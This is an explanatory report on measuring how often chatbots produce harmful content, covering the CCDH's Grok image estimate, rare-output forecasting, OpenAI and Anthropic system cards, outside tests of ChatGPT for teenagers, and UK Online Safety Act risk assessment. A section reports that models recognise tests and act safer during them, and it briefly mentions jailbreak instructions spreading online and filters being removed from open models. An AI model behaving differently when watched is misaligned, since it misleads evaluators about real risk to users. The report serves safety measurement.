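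Replaying whole conversations works poorly because each user message responds to what the old version said. If the old version asked a user whether she was safe and she replied "not really", her reply may make no sense if the new version asks something else. The developer can avoid this by giving the new version the conversation up to a certain point and judging only its next answer. This shows how the new version handles a difficult moment, but not whether its own earlier answers would have led to that moment.

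Replays reduce users' privacy even if no person reads the messages, because the developer has to keep them for longer and use them for a purpose that users may not have expected. Old messages also can't show how people will use a new feature. For example, if users have never been able to upload photographs, there are no past requests to alter one.

The developer can get consent from volunteers in advance, but people who know that researchers are watching may behave differently, and those planning a crime are unlikely to sign up. Volunteers also produce little evidence about rare harms. If 1,000 volunteers each received 50 answers, only about 5 of the 50,000 answers would be harmful at the 0.01% rate for ordinary use.

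### User reports and surveys

User reports are cheap to collect and intrude little on privacy, because the user chooses what to send. They can reveal kinds of harm that the provider's tests missed. However, they are a poor measure of prevalence, because users have no reason to report harmful content that they wanted or that they don't recognize as harmful, as when a teenager mistakes a dangerous diet plan for good advice.

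Suppose users report 1 in 100 of the harmful outputs from ordinary use and sensitive requests in the example above, and none of those from deliberate misuse. The provider would receive only 144 reports, although there were 24,400 harmful outputs. If the number of reports doubled, the cause could be more harmful outputs or a more visible report button.

Surveys can cover many services at once, including those whose providers publish nothing. Ofcom's November 2026 research, which Telecompaper summarises, found that 81% of 11- to 17-year-olds had used an AI chatbot in the previous six months, and 35% of those users did so every day.

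Small risks add up with daily use. A child who gets 20 answers a day will get 7,300 in a year. If 0.01% of answers are harmful, the average child would receive 0.73 harmful answers a year, and about half of such children would receive at least one. This assumes that every child faces the same risk with every answer, but a child who talks to a chatbot about self-harm probably faces a much higher risk than one who uses it for French homework.

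Researchers can't verify what a chatbot said from a survey. Children may forget an answer, feel too embarrassed to mention it or not realise that it was harmful, and those in the most trouble may not take part. Anonymous surveys intrude less on children's privacy, but questions about suicide or eating disorders can still upset a child, so researchers need to have support available.

### The estimate of Grok's sexualised images

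Outsiders can rarely take a random sample of a chatbot's outputs, but Grok posted its images publicly on X, including those that led Ofcom to investigate the platform. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that researches online hate and disinformation, used these public posts to estimate how many of the images were sexualised.

Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times article, report that the CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 images that Grok made between 29 December and 8 January. (Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* gives the end date as 9 January.) The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the CCDH's results, which it scaled up to a total of 4.6 million images:

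| | In the sample of 20,000 | Share | CCDH's estimate for all images | 95% interval for the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexualised images | 12,995 | 65% | 3,002,712 | 2.97 million to 3.03 million |
| Sexualised images, likely of children | 101 | 0.5% | 23,338 | 19,200 to 28,300 |

The intervals in the last column were calculated for this report using the Wilson method. The CCDH's two estimates are consistent, since both imply a total of about 4.62 million images. Chance could have moved the estimate for children by about 20% in either direction, but the estimate for all sexualised images, which comes from a much larger count, by only about 1%.

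Other sources of error could matter more. The CCDH used AI to help label the images, and the Times's account gives no error rate for the labels. If the software wrongly labelled 1 in 1,000 of the other sexualised images as showing children, about 13 of the 101 would be false positives. It could also have missed some images of children.

The result also depends on the definition of "sexualised". The CCDH counted an image as sexualised if it showed a person in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. This includes some legal images, such as a picture of an adult who agreed to appear in a bikini. The 3 million is therefore not an estimate of intimate images made without consent, and the 23,338 is not an estimate of CSAM.

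The Times made a lower estimate. It used one AI model to find images of women among 525,000 images that Grok posted from 1 to 7 January, and another to decide which were sexual, and its staff then checked a selection. It concluded that at least 41% of Grok's 4.4 million posts over nine days, or 1.8 million, probably contained sexualised images of women. The Times and CCDH estimates don't necessarily conflict, because the Times counted only women and meant its figure to be conservative, while the CCDH also counted men and children. TechSpot reports that a researcher named Oh put the sexualised share at 85%.

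None of these estimates describes Grok's normal use. Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before 31 December. That day Elon Musk, who owns X and xAI, shared an image Grok had made of him in a bikini, and Grok posted about 14 times as many images over the next nine days. The estimates also leave out images people made privately in Grok's app or on its website.

X and xAI did not respond to the Times's request for comment. Before the CCDH published its estimate, X had said it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity. TechSpot quotes a spokesperson as saying that X removes illegal content, permanently suspends accounts and works with the authorities. Musk sued the CCDH in 2023 over how it collected data for a study of hate speech on X. A court dismissed the case, and an appeal was pending in January 2026.

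On 8 January X limited image creation by Grok's account to paying users, and it later barred requests for images of real people in revealing clothing. According to Conger and colleagues, Grok then ignored most requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. Images of women in one-piece bathing suits would meet the CCDH's definition, so a new sample judged by that definition might show less improvement than a count of bikinis would.

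### Forecasting rare outputs from a small test

A developer can't sample live traffic before launch, and a test of 1,000 prompts will almost certainly miss a harm that occurs once in 10 million outputs. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, developed a way to forecast such failures from a small test. Their method predicts what happens when users send many more requests of the same kind, unlike Feng and colleagues' method, described earlier, which covers people repeating the same requests.

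The method starts by sending each prompt to the model many times. The share of harmful answers is the prompt's elicitation probability. A prompt that gets 2 harmful answers in 500 has an elicitation probability of 0.4%, but a tester who sent it only once would probably record it as safe.

The more prompts people send, the more dangerous the worst of them is likely to be. Let pₙ be the elicitation probability that only 1 prompt in n reaches. Jones and colleagues found that, among the most dangerous prompts, the negative logarithm of pₙ tends to shrink as a power of n:

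−ln(pₙ) = c × n⁻ᵏ

Here c and k are constants that depend on the model, the harm and the kind of prompt. Taking logarithms again turns the curve into a straight line:

ln(−ln(pₙ)) = ln(c) − k × ln(n)

The developer fits this line to the ten prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities, then extends it to a larger n.

For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, 1 prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.1%, and 1 in 1,000 has a probability of at least 1%. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 6.91 and 4.61, so going from 1 prompt in 100 to 1 in 1,000 divides the value by 1.5. If the pattern continues, the values for 1 prompt in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 are 3.07 and 2.05.

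| Number of prompts (n) | −ln(pₙ) | Forecast for the worst prompt (pₙ) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 4.61 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 3.07 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 | 2.05 | 12.9% |

The worst of 100,000 prompts would therefore produce a harmful answer about one time in eight, compared with one time in a hundred for the worst prompt in the test. A real forecast would use the ten highest values instead of two.

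The method can also estimate the chance that sending n prompts once each will produce at least one harmful output. This is most useful for harms so serious that a single case matters, such as instructions for a chemical weapon. If each output had a one in a billion chance of being harmful, 100 million outputs would have a 9.5% chance of including at least one harmful output. For the earlier service with 24,400 expected harmful outputs, the chance is effectively 100%, so estimating it would add no useful information.

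### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 requests for each. The researchers made forecasts from as few as 100 requests and checked them against sets of up to 90,000. Most of the tests measured the chance that a Claude model from 2024 would produce one particular harmful sentence.

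The forecast for the worst prompt was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Some of the other forecasts were far off, and the average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to the scores of all the prompts, was off by a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. Underestimates are more worrying than overestimates because they could persuade a developer to release an unsafe model.

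The researchers also ran a more realistic test, sampling full answers and checking them for a keyword, such as "bleach" in instructions for chlorine gas. Their forecasts of the worst prompt's elicitation probability were off by 17 percentage points on average, and were right 75% of the time about whether it would exceed 50%. Keyword matching is a crude measure, since an answer can mention bleach in a safety warning.

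A developer would need to be cautious about using the method for a category such as self-harm. Repeated sampling is expensive, since 1,000 prompts with 100 answers each make 100,000 outputs to judge. Jones and colleagues suggest saving money by stopping early on prompts that are unlikely to be among the worst. The judge also has to be very accurate. If it wrongly flags 1 harmless answer in 100, every prompt will seem to have an elicitation probability of at least about 1%, and the line will be meaningless.

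The forecasts also assume that future users will send the same kinds of prompts as those in the test. Jones and colleagues never checked a forecast for a set more than 1,000 times as large as the test set. They expect the pattern to continue beyond that, but forecasting from 1,000 prompts to 100 million would extend it by a factor of 100,000.

### Long conversations and later changes

Single-prompt tests can badly underestimate prevalence if a chatbot becomes less safe as a conversation goes on. Suppose 99 of every 100 conversations contain 4 answers each and one contains 200. That one conversation contains a third of all the answers. If the violation rate is 0.01% for the first 20 answers in a conversation and 0.1% after that, the overall rate is 0.037%, nearly four times the 0.01% that single-prompt tests would measure.

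OpenAI built a separate test of long conversations based on real situations, which it chose because the model was likely to fail in them. It estimated that its latest models remained more than 95% reliable, but didn't specify in its announcement whether that meant 95% of answers or 95% of whole conversations. If 5% of answers failed, a conversation with 40 answers would contain two bad ones on average.

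An estimate can also go out of date when users change their behaviour. If instructions for getting round a chatbot's filters spread online, deliberate misuse might rise from 0.1% of traffic to 1%. In the weighted example, this would raise prevalence from 0.0244% to 0.114% without any change to the model. The surge in Grok's images shows how quickly people's requests can change. A provider that updates the model, its hidden instructions or its filters would also need to measure the violation rates again.

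If anyone can download a model, its developer has no live traffic to sample and may not know how people use it. Users can remove the filters or train the model further so that it stops refusing. Even a few modified copies could matter. If they produced 1 million outputs and 5% were harmful, that would be 50,000 harmful outputs, twice as many as among the 100 million outputs in the earlier example. For lawful categories of content, the developer could modify a copy itself and measure the violation rate. This would show how dangerous a modified copy can be, but not how many people use one.

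### Models that recognise a test

Weighted test results, replayed conversations and forecasts all depend on the model behaving in tests as it does with real users. O'Brien warns in *Evaluation Awareness* that advanced models can increasingly detect when someone is testing them, and that some then adjust their answers to seem safer.

AISI published its latest findings in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) on 2 December. In 96% of runs in a pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's Chinese news report on the findings, *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). A model can consider this without concluding that it is in a test, and can reach that conclusion without changing its answer, so the 96% figure doesn't measure how many results were misleading.

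Anthropic's own figures come closer to measuring how recognising a test affects behaviour. Its researchers examined the model's internal activity during automated behavioural tests, and a judge scored how far any recognition of the test had shaped what the model did. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 scored high enough to link recognition to a particular choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema objects that Anthropic does little to estimate how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

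Experiments suggest that models look safer than they are when they recognise that they are being tested. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk about work at the testing organisation Apollo Research, Hobbhahn (2025) reports that models did more covert harm when researchers removed their awareness of being tested, and less when researchers added it. The effect could be smaller for harmful content such as bad dieting advice, which is different from covert harm.

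Suppose a model recognises 40% of test prompts as tests and answers all of those safely. If the measured violation rate is 0.6%, the rate on the other prompts is 1%. The rate with real users would also be close to 1% if they send similar prompts and the model rarely mistakes those for tests. Evaluators need to know how often recognition changes an answer to make this correction reliably.

Replaying real messages may help, because they look less like a test than prompts written by researchers. The best check is to compare the forecast with a live sample after launch. If the weighted calculation predicts 24 harmful outputs in 100,000 and a careful review of 100,000 randomly sampled outputs finds 60, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The developer should then check whether its traffic shares were wrong, whether long conversations were worse than expected, and whether the model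 behaves differently in tests.

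## What developers and outside testers have reported

When OpenAI updated ChatGPT in August 2026, it reported that the new model failed 1.3% of the time on its self-harm test for users under 18. Over the following weeks, a nonprofit tested ChatGPT on teenagers' accounts and found that it missed more than a quarter of the crisis referrals that psychiatrists thought necessary. Both figures could be right, because OpenAI counted replies that broke its rules, while the nonprofit counted missing referrals.

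Developers publish most of their figures in system cards, documents released with a new model that describe how the developer tested it. Outside testers usually work on the finished product and often pose as children or people in distress.

### OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for the August update, covers GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to ChatGPT Plus and Pro subscribers. OpenAI reports the share of replies that did not break its policies, so the failure rate is 100% minus that figure.

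The main test uses conversations based on difficult examples from real use. OpenAI built it around cases that its existing models handled badly, and warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic. It tested the model without ChatGPT's surrounding safeguards, and at the lowest reasoning setting because most usage is at that level. The failure rates were:

- 0.3% for nonviolent illicit behaviour
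- 1.8% for hate
- 4.1% for violent illicit behaviour
- 6.6% for self-harm
- 7.8% for sexual content involving minors
- 8.6% for other disallowed sexual content
- 9.4% for extremism
- 23.5% for gore

Some of these rates probably come from very few conversations. OpenAI doesn't give the number of conversations beside the scores, but the six models it compares on extremism all scored 0.943, 0.925 or 0.906, which match 50, 49 and 48 out of 53. The hate scores fit a set of 57 in the same way. If the extremism set has 53 conversations, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 5 of them, and the 95% confidence interval for its failure rate runs from about 4% to 20%. The model it replaced would have failed on 3, so the rise from 5.7% to 9.4% would be a difference of two conversations.

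The August card was the first in which OpenAI included separate tests for users under 18, with stricter rules than for adults. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate was 1.3% for self-harm, 2.9% for sexual content, 7.9% for emotional reliance on the chatbot, 12.8% for gore, 13.5% for age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges, and 19.2% for eating disorders, down from 36.5% for the previous model. OpenAI found no statistically significant difference between the two models in any under-18 category. A fall as large as the one for eating disorders would normally be significant with about 50 independent conversations per model, so this test set may be small too.

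The self-harm rate is lower for teenagers than for adults, but this doesn't show that the model is safer with teenagers, because the two tests use different conversations and the adult ones may be harder.

OpenAI also ran tests in which a program plays a user and responds to the chatbot. The failure rate was 1.9% for mental health, 3.9% for emotional reliance and 9.9% for self-harm. The previous model's rate for self-harm was 3.3%, and this time the difference was statistically significant. OpenAI still released the model, reporting that it had seen no increase in undesirable responses during experiments with live users and that it planned to investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results. A live experiment is closer to real use, but few of its conversations would concern self-harm, so it could easily miss a change that affected only users at risk.

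The 9.9% is a share of messages, so if each conversation contained ten replies, anywhere from about 10% to 99% of conversations could include a bad one. OpenAI's main test judges only the last reply in a prewritten conversation, so its 6.6% for self-harm isn't comparable with the 9.9%.

### Newer cards from OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six under-18 categories, with the largest gains on eating disorders and on age-restricted goods and challenges. OpenAI ran these tests with its protections for teenagers in place. It also tested conversations about self-harm and violence in which no single message reveals the user's intent. Such conversations are closer to many real crises than a blunt request for instructions is.

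The card also shows how the choice of prompts can make a new model look better. For one test, attacker programs wrote prompts designed to defeat earlier GPT models, so, as OpenAI points out, those models were expected to do worse. A second attacker, which had played no part in training, wrote half of the prompts. Including it checks whether the new model only learned to resist familiar attacks, but doesn't remove the older models' disadvantage.

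OpenAI has published at least two more cards since then. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), dated 7 October, again includes tests for under-18s and tests with simulated users, along with MentalHealthBench. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI found the new models had become less resistant to jailbreaks, and that it adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did, which makes a good score harder to interpret.

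Anthropic groups its tests differently. For Claude Opus 5, it tested compliance with its usage policy, user wellbeing, child safety, and bias and integrity. It sent the model harmful requests, and also harmless ones on sensitive subjects to measure over-refusal. Opus 5 performed about as well as its predecessor, Opus 4.8. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic updated part of its multi-turn test to keep up with new tactics. Such updates keep the test from becoming too easy, but they make scores from different system cards harder to compare.

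Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did, but did about as well as Mythos 5 in longer conversations. The safety instructions on claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot service, improved the model's handling of harmful requests.

The table sets these tests side by side. Its figures for GPT-5.6 Sol are failure rates for the best and worst categories.

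| Test | Prompts | Model or system | What counts as a failure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, main test | Hard cases from real use; last reply judged | Model | Reply that OpenAI's policy disallows | 0.3% to 23.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, under 18 | Hard cases from real use, some adversarial | Apparently the model | Reply that breaks OpenAI's rules for teenagers | 1.3% to 19.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, image input | Disallowed requests that combine text and a picture | Apparently the model | Unsafe reply | 1.4% to 7.7% |
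| GPT-5.6 Sol, simulated users | Long adversarial conversations; every reply judged | Apparently the model | Message that breaks OpenAI's policy | 1.9% to 9.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, under 18 | Hard cases from real use, some adversarial | Model with teenage protections | Reply that breaks OpenAI's rules for teenagers | Better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, one turn | Single harmful requests | Model, with checks on claude.ai | Response that Anthropic considers undesirable | Somewhat worse than recent Claude models |
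| Claude Mythos 5.1, many turns | Longer conversations | Model, with checks on claude.ai | Response that Anthropic considers undesirable | About the same as Mythos 5 |

Nobody can rank OpenAI's models against Anthropic's from these results, because each company wrote its own prompts, tested against its own policies and chose its own judges. OpenAI advises against comparing scores even between its own cards, because its policies, prompts and automated judges change over time. The safest comparisons are between models' scores in the same category of the same test in one card, and even those can depend on a handful of conversations.

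### How the categories compare with the UK's

The August GPT-5.6 card covers several categories from the Online Safety Act, but seldom with the same boundaries. Its closest category to terrorism is "extremism", and its closest to child sexual abuse is "sexual/minors". It doesn't score fraud, drugs or weapons separately; they presumably fall under its two categories of illicit behaviour. It also doesn't score suicide separately from self-harm.

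The card has no separate score for harassment, controlling behaviour, foreign interference or animal cruelty. Among the categories for children, it has none for bullying or depression content. Body stigma may fall partly under eating disorders, since OpenAI's rules for teenagers group body-image risks with eating disorders. A provider using GPT-5.6 in a service for British children would need its own tests for all of these.

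The tests on this card cover text output, so they don't measure how often a system makes intimate images of people without their consent. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists separate cards for its image generator, ChatGPT Images 2.6, and for a classifier that detects CSAM. A provider assessing an image service would need to start with those cards.

OpenAI also reports on emotional reliance, which the Act does not name as a category. A chatbot that tells a lonely boy he needs no other friends would fail OpenAI's test, but it might not produce any content that the Act lists.

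### Common Sense Media's test of ChatGPT

OpenAI introduced a set of protections called ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026. Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that advises parents on technology, tested ChatGPT on teenagers' accounts before and after the launch. Its report, *ChatGPT for Teens*, covers more than 4,000 prompts, about half sent between 13 July and 17 August and half between 25 August and 28 September. The nonprofit rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18 and called on OpenAI to stop marketing ChatGPT for Teens until it was safe.

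The test of crisis support used 390 different prompts about mental health. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of them warranted a referral. Testers recorded whether each reply named a crisis hotline, a specific kind of professional or a general medical resource, and separately whether it encouraged the teenager to talk to a trusted adult. After the launch, ChatGPT missed more than one in four of the warranted referrals.

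A separate panel of four experts, including practising psychiatrists, scored the quality of the replies. Common Sense Media did not calculate how often its raters agreed. Raters can easily tell whether a reply names a hotline, so disagreement probably has little effect on the findings about missed referrals. It could affect the quality scores much more, since psychiatrists disagreed widely in the study of mental health ratings described earlier.

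Some of ChatGPT's protections worked, such as its refusal of explicit sexual role-play, but it fell below a 95% threshold on three of five severe harms that Common Sense Media treats as "red lines". That threshold is demanding, and OpenAI's own scores for GPT-5.6 Sol would fall below it in four of the six under-18 categories. OpenAI describes those scores as strong performance, so much of the disagreement between the two organisations is about how many failures are acceptable.

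Common Sense Media also tested the alerts that ChatGPT is supposed to send to parents in some high-risk situations. Testers created more than a dozen new teenage accounts, linked each to a parent's account, and played four characters in crisis for five minutes to an hour. No parent received an alert, including when testers played a 14-year-old asking for a plan to end her life and a 13-year-old asking how to cut more deeply.

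After reviewing a draft, OpenAI told Common Sense Media that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can work. Some of the test accounts had been linked for less time than that. Common Sense Media stood by its interpretation that alerts depend more on an account's history than on the severity of what the child writes. The objection weakens the evidence considerably. With no alerts from 13 eligible accounts, the true chance of an alert could be as high as 21%, but with only 5 eligible accounts it could be as high as 45%.

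Accounts with weeks of crisis conversations did produce some alerts. One received two alerts over 990 prompts before the launch, the first three hours after the first crisis-level message and the second three days after. Another received two over 450 prompts after the launch, each within an hour of testing on the subject. These results support the idea that an account's history affects alerts, although four alerts are too few to show what triggers them.

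A model change also weakens the comparison between the two periods. OpenAI replaced the model for Plus subscribers on 6 August, in the middle of the first period, when all the test accounts were on the Plus plan. Some of the "before" tests therefore probably used the old model and some the new one. Common Sense Media acknowledges that it can't separate the effects of model changes from those of the teenage mode.

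It also tested accounts registered to adults. OpenAI says ChatGPT can estimate a user's age from how they use it, but none of these accounts switched to the teenage mode over many days of testing, even when the tester claimed to be 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it. OpenAI's under-18 results describe how the model behaves when it has been told, or has predicted, that the user is young, so they don't apply to a child who lied about her age and is still treated as an adult.

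### Other outside tests

A year earlier, Common Sense Media had tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI. Its report, *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025), found that the chatbots had become better at handling explicit mentions of suicide and self-harm, but still considered them unsafe for teenagers seeking support. It also found failures on conditions including anxiety, eating disorders, mania and psychosis, in which the signs of danger may be less obvious. Dupré's *Report Finds That Leading Chatbots Are a Disaster for Teens* quotes Common Sense Media's finding that performance "degraded dramatically" in longer conversations.

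Purpose-built services can do better or worse than general assistants. Common Sense Media's *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens* (2026) describes more than 3,100 exchanges with five AI therapy apps, covering 13 conditions. Common Sense Media rated one of the most popular apps unacceptable but identified a safer design. If testers had spread the exchanges evenly, each app would have had about 48 for each condition. That is enough to find a common failure but not to rank the apps reliably on a particular condition, because an app with no failures in 48 exchanges could still fail up to about 6% of the time.

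In its later ChatGPT report, Common Sense Media reports that explicit disclosures on AI mental health apps designed for teenagers led to a phone call to a parent or guardian within 15 minutes. ChatGPT is a much larger service with many other uses, and an automatic call could frighten a child whose parent is abusive. Still, these apps show that much faster alerts are technically possible.

Common Sense Media (2026) assessed Grok in January, during the scandal over its sexualised images. It concluded that Grok was unsafe for teenagers because it did not adequately identify users under 18, had weak safeguards, and frequently produced sexual and violent material.

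The Center for Countering Digital Hate, which later estimated the number of those images, has also tested ChatGPT's advice to teenagers. Its chief executive, Imran Ahmed, complains in FOX 29's *ChatGPT gave dangerous advice to teens in watchdog test, new report finds* that a real friend would refuse but "this AI keeps saying yes". OpenAI's reply didn't dispute that such failures happen. It said that conversations can begin harmlessly and "shift into more sensitive territory", and that its work was continuing. As the article notes, the test couldn't show how many real teenagers had received dangerous advice.

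At the time of that test, Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT a "moderate risk" for teenagers. It raised the rating to high in October 2025 and to unacceptable in 2026. These ratings combine the severity and likelihood of harm, so the change doesn't necessarily mean a larger share of ChatGPT's replies had become harmful.

### Why the figures differ

A developer and an outside tester can report different failure rates mostly because they define failure differently. Suppose a model answers 200 prompts from a teenager in crisis. Three replies encourage self-harm or explain how to do it, and 52 fail to mention any source of help. A developer that counts only dangerous content would report a failure rate of 1.5%, while a charity that counts missing referrals would report 26%. The developer's criterion is closer to the Act's definition of primary priority content, but the charity's may better reflect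 what a psychiatrist would want from the reply.

The choice of prompts also affects failure rates, though it doesn't always favour developers. OpenAI introduced its harder test because its models had come close to a perfect score on the earlier one. A near-zero failure rate may mean only that the test is too easy for the model. Failure rates on OpenAI's harder test are well above zero in most categories because the company selected cases that were difficult for its models. Outside testers also choose difficult cases, such as a girl with a history of eating disorders who asks for help with a strict diet. None of these sets of prompts is a random sample of what teenagers write.

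A developer's figures should usually be worse when it tests a model without the product's safeguards. For instance, GPT-5.6 Sol failed more often than its predecessor on disallowed sexual content, and OpenAI relied on an additional safeguard to keep graphic erotic content from users. If safeguards work, an outside tester using ChatGPT should see fewer failures than OpenAI did. Testing without safeguards therefore can't explain why outside testers find more failures, unless the safeguards fail to activate. The accounts that ChatGPT continued to treat as adults are one example.

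A developer that judges only the last reply in a short conversation can also miss failures that appear in longer ones. OpenAI's use of simulated users is a good response to this problem. It revealed a large increase in self-harm failures that did not appear in the main test, where the two models scored 0.937 and 0.934.

Developers and outside testers both choose what to emphasise. Anthropic introduced its safety results for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by stating that the models generally performed similarly to earlier ones. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* points out that the models had become worse at handling self-harm risks. Simula's researchers considered this the clearest sign that Anthropic had presented the model more favourably than the evidence justified, though they acknowledged that the regressions were in the card. They found a similar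 pattern in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5.

Campaigning organisations have the opposite incentive. Alarming conversations get more attention than sensible ones, and campaigners might never publicise a test that found no problems. Publishing every prompt and reply would let readers check for selective reporting, but it could give teenagers a guide to obtaining harmful answers. Testers could instead give trusted researchers access to the full set and publish the counts for every category, including those in which the chatbot did well.

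### Checking two of the figures

OpenAI's figure of 1.3% for self-harm and Common Sense Media's figure of "more than one in four" seem to describe the same danger to the same group of users. A reader would need to know more about how each organisation produced its figure before relying on either.

| Question | OpenAI's 1.3% | Common Sense Media's "more than one in four" |
|---|---|---|
| What was a failure? | A reply that broke OpenAI's rules for teenagers. The reader needs examples just inside and just outside the rules. | A missed crisis referral. The reader also needs the share of replies that were dangerous in themselves. |
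| What were the prompts? | Hard examples based on real use. The reader needs their number and how OpenAI selected them. | Mental-health prompts, 201 of which warranted a referral. The reader needs the results for each condition and the number of repeats. |
| Who judged? | Apparently an automated judge. The reader needs its error rates on these replies. | Human testers. The reader needs a second person's labels for a sample of replies. |
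| What was tested? | GPT-5.6 Sol under teenage rules. The reader needs to know which safeguards were on. | ChatGPT on teenagers' accounts. The reader needs to know which model gave each reply. |
| How precise is it? | The reader needs the number of independent conversations. | The reader needs the exact count, and an interval that allows for repeated prompts. |

The judge's error rates matter most for the 1.3%. If an automated judge missed half of the failures and raised no false alarms, the true rate would be 2.6%. For the missed referrals, what the replies did contain matters most. A reply that urges a girl to wake her mother and stay with her but names no hotline or professional counts as a missed referral under Common Sense Media's definition of a resource. It would still be much better than one that gives a hotline number after explaining how to cut more deeply.

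## Setting a threshold and recording the result in a risk assessment

The Online Safety Act sets no acceptable violation rate for chatbots. A provider that measures a rate of 1.2% therefore has to choose its own threshold to decide whether to release the chatbot, and then explain in its risk assessment what the test result means for users.

### How Ofcom's risk assessment uses evidence

Ofcom's *Risk Assessment Guidance and Risk Profiles* (2026) recommends four steps for assessing illegal content:

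1. Identify the kinds of illegal content to assess, and check the service against Ofcom's Risk Profiles, which list features linked to each kind, such as group messaging.
2. Gather evidence and give each of the 18 kinds a risk level.
3. Choose safety measures, put them in place and write up the assessment.
4. Report the findings to the people who oversee risk, monitor whether the measures work and keep the assessment up to date.

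Ofcom expects every provider to consider core evidence, which includes the Risk Profiles, users' complaints, user data such as ages, reviews of past incidents, and evidence of how well existing safeguards work. Enhanced evidence includes product testing, moderation results, expert advice, research, audits and consultation with users. Services with more than 7 million monthly UK users will usually need some enhanced evidence. Smaller services will usually need some too if they have several risk factors for a kind of content, or if their core evidence leaves the level of risk unclear.

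Testing a chatbot with prompts fits under product testing, although Ofcom's main example is comparing versions of a recommender system. Ofcom considers product testing particularly appropriate for new features that few services have used before. A new chatbot has no complaints or past incidents to learn from, so it will usually need product testing. In an implementation plan updated in July 2026, Ofcom (2023) also says it has told major services used by children that it expects proper testing before they launch new products.

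Test results that a provider already holds count as core evidence, under the heading of other relevant information. A provider whose chatbot tested badly therefore can't leave the result out on the grounds that testing was optional. Ofcom warns that an assessment that ignores core evidence may not meet the Act's requirement to be "suitable and sufficient".

Ofcom's *Children's Risk Assessment Guidance and Children's Risk Profiles* divides evidence in the same way. A provider can do both assessments at once but must keep a separate record of each.

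### From likelihood and impact to a risk level

The provider judges how likely users are to encounter each kind of illegal content and how much harm it would do, then combines the two judgements into a single risk level. This table summarises Ofcom's general guidance.

| Level | Likelihood | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| High | Significant evidence of the content, or many risk factors and no effective safeguards | Severe harm, even to a few people, or harm to many; more likely above 7 million monthly UK users |
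| Medium | Some evidence, or several risk factors and safeguards that the provider can't show to be effective | Moderate harm; more likely between 700,000 and 7 million users |
| Low | No evidence and few or no risk factors, or very effective safeguards | Few people affected, and none severely |
| Negligible | Content impossible or extremely unlikely | Not applicable |

The table has no violation rates, and Ofcom tells providers not to apply it mechanically. If the evidence is inconclusive, they should choose the higher level. The level matters because some measures in Ofcom's codes of practice apply only to services with a medium or high risk of particular harms.

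User-to-user services must also assign CSAM images a separate risk level, and Ofcom's guidance on this covers images that users generate. The level can be based on the service's features and safeguards, so a provider can assign one without knowing how often its model generates CSAM, which it cannot lawfully measure. If an image generator has many of the listed risk factors, such as child users and group messaging, Ofcom would normally expect a high rating even if nobody has found CSAM on the service.

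### Choosing a threshold before the test

In its 2024 paper on red teaming, Ofcom advises evaluators to set a safety threshold above which they would consider a model unsafe for a given harm, but it doesn't suggest any numbers. The provider should choose the threshold before the test, because once it has seen a rate of 1.2%, it will be tempted to decide that 1.5% is acceptable.

Suppose a messaging app with 900,000 monthly UK users, including teenagers, plans to add a chatbot to its group chats. Other members can read the replies, so the illegal content duties should apply. The provider estimates that the chatbot will receive 5,000 requests a month to encourage or help with serious self-harm.

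Severity matters most in setting the threshold. A provider might accept mild insults in 1% of replies, but the same rate for replies that urge someone to injure themselves badly would mean 50 such replies a month. The provider in this example chooses a limit of 0.5%, or 25 a month. That is still a judgement about how much harm to risk, so the record should give the reasons and name the person who approved it.

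The number of users matters too. A service with ten times as many requests would need a rate of 0.05% to stay within 25 harmful replies a month. But a limit on the monthly total isn't enough, because a service with only 25 requests a month could meet it even if every reply was harmful. A provider should therefore limit the risk to each person who asks, and lower that limit if the total would otherwise be too high.

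Children's access is a reason to set a stricter limit. If the provider can't reliably separate children from adults, as in a mixed-age group chat, the limit for children should apply to everyone.

A lower threshold also needs a larger test. By the rule of three, a provider needs 600 independent prompts with no harmful replies to show that the rate is below about 0.5%, and 6,000 to show that it is below 0.05%.

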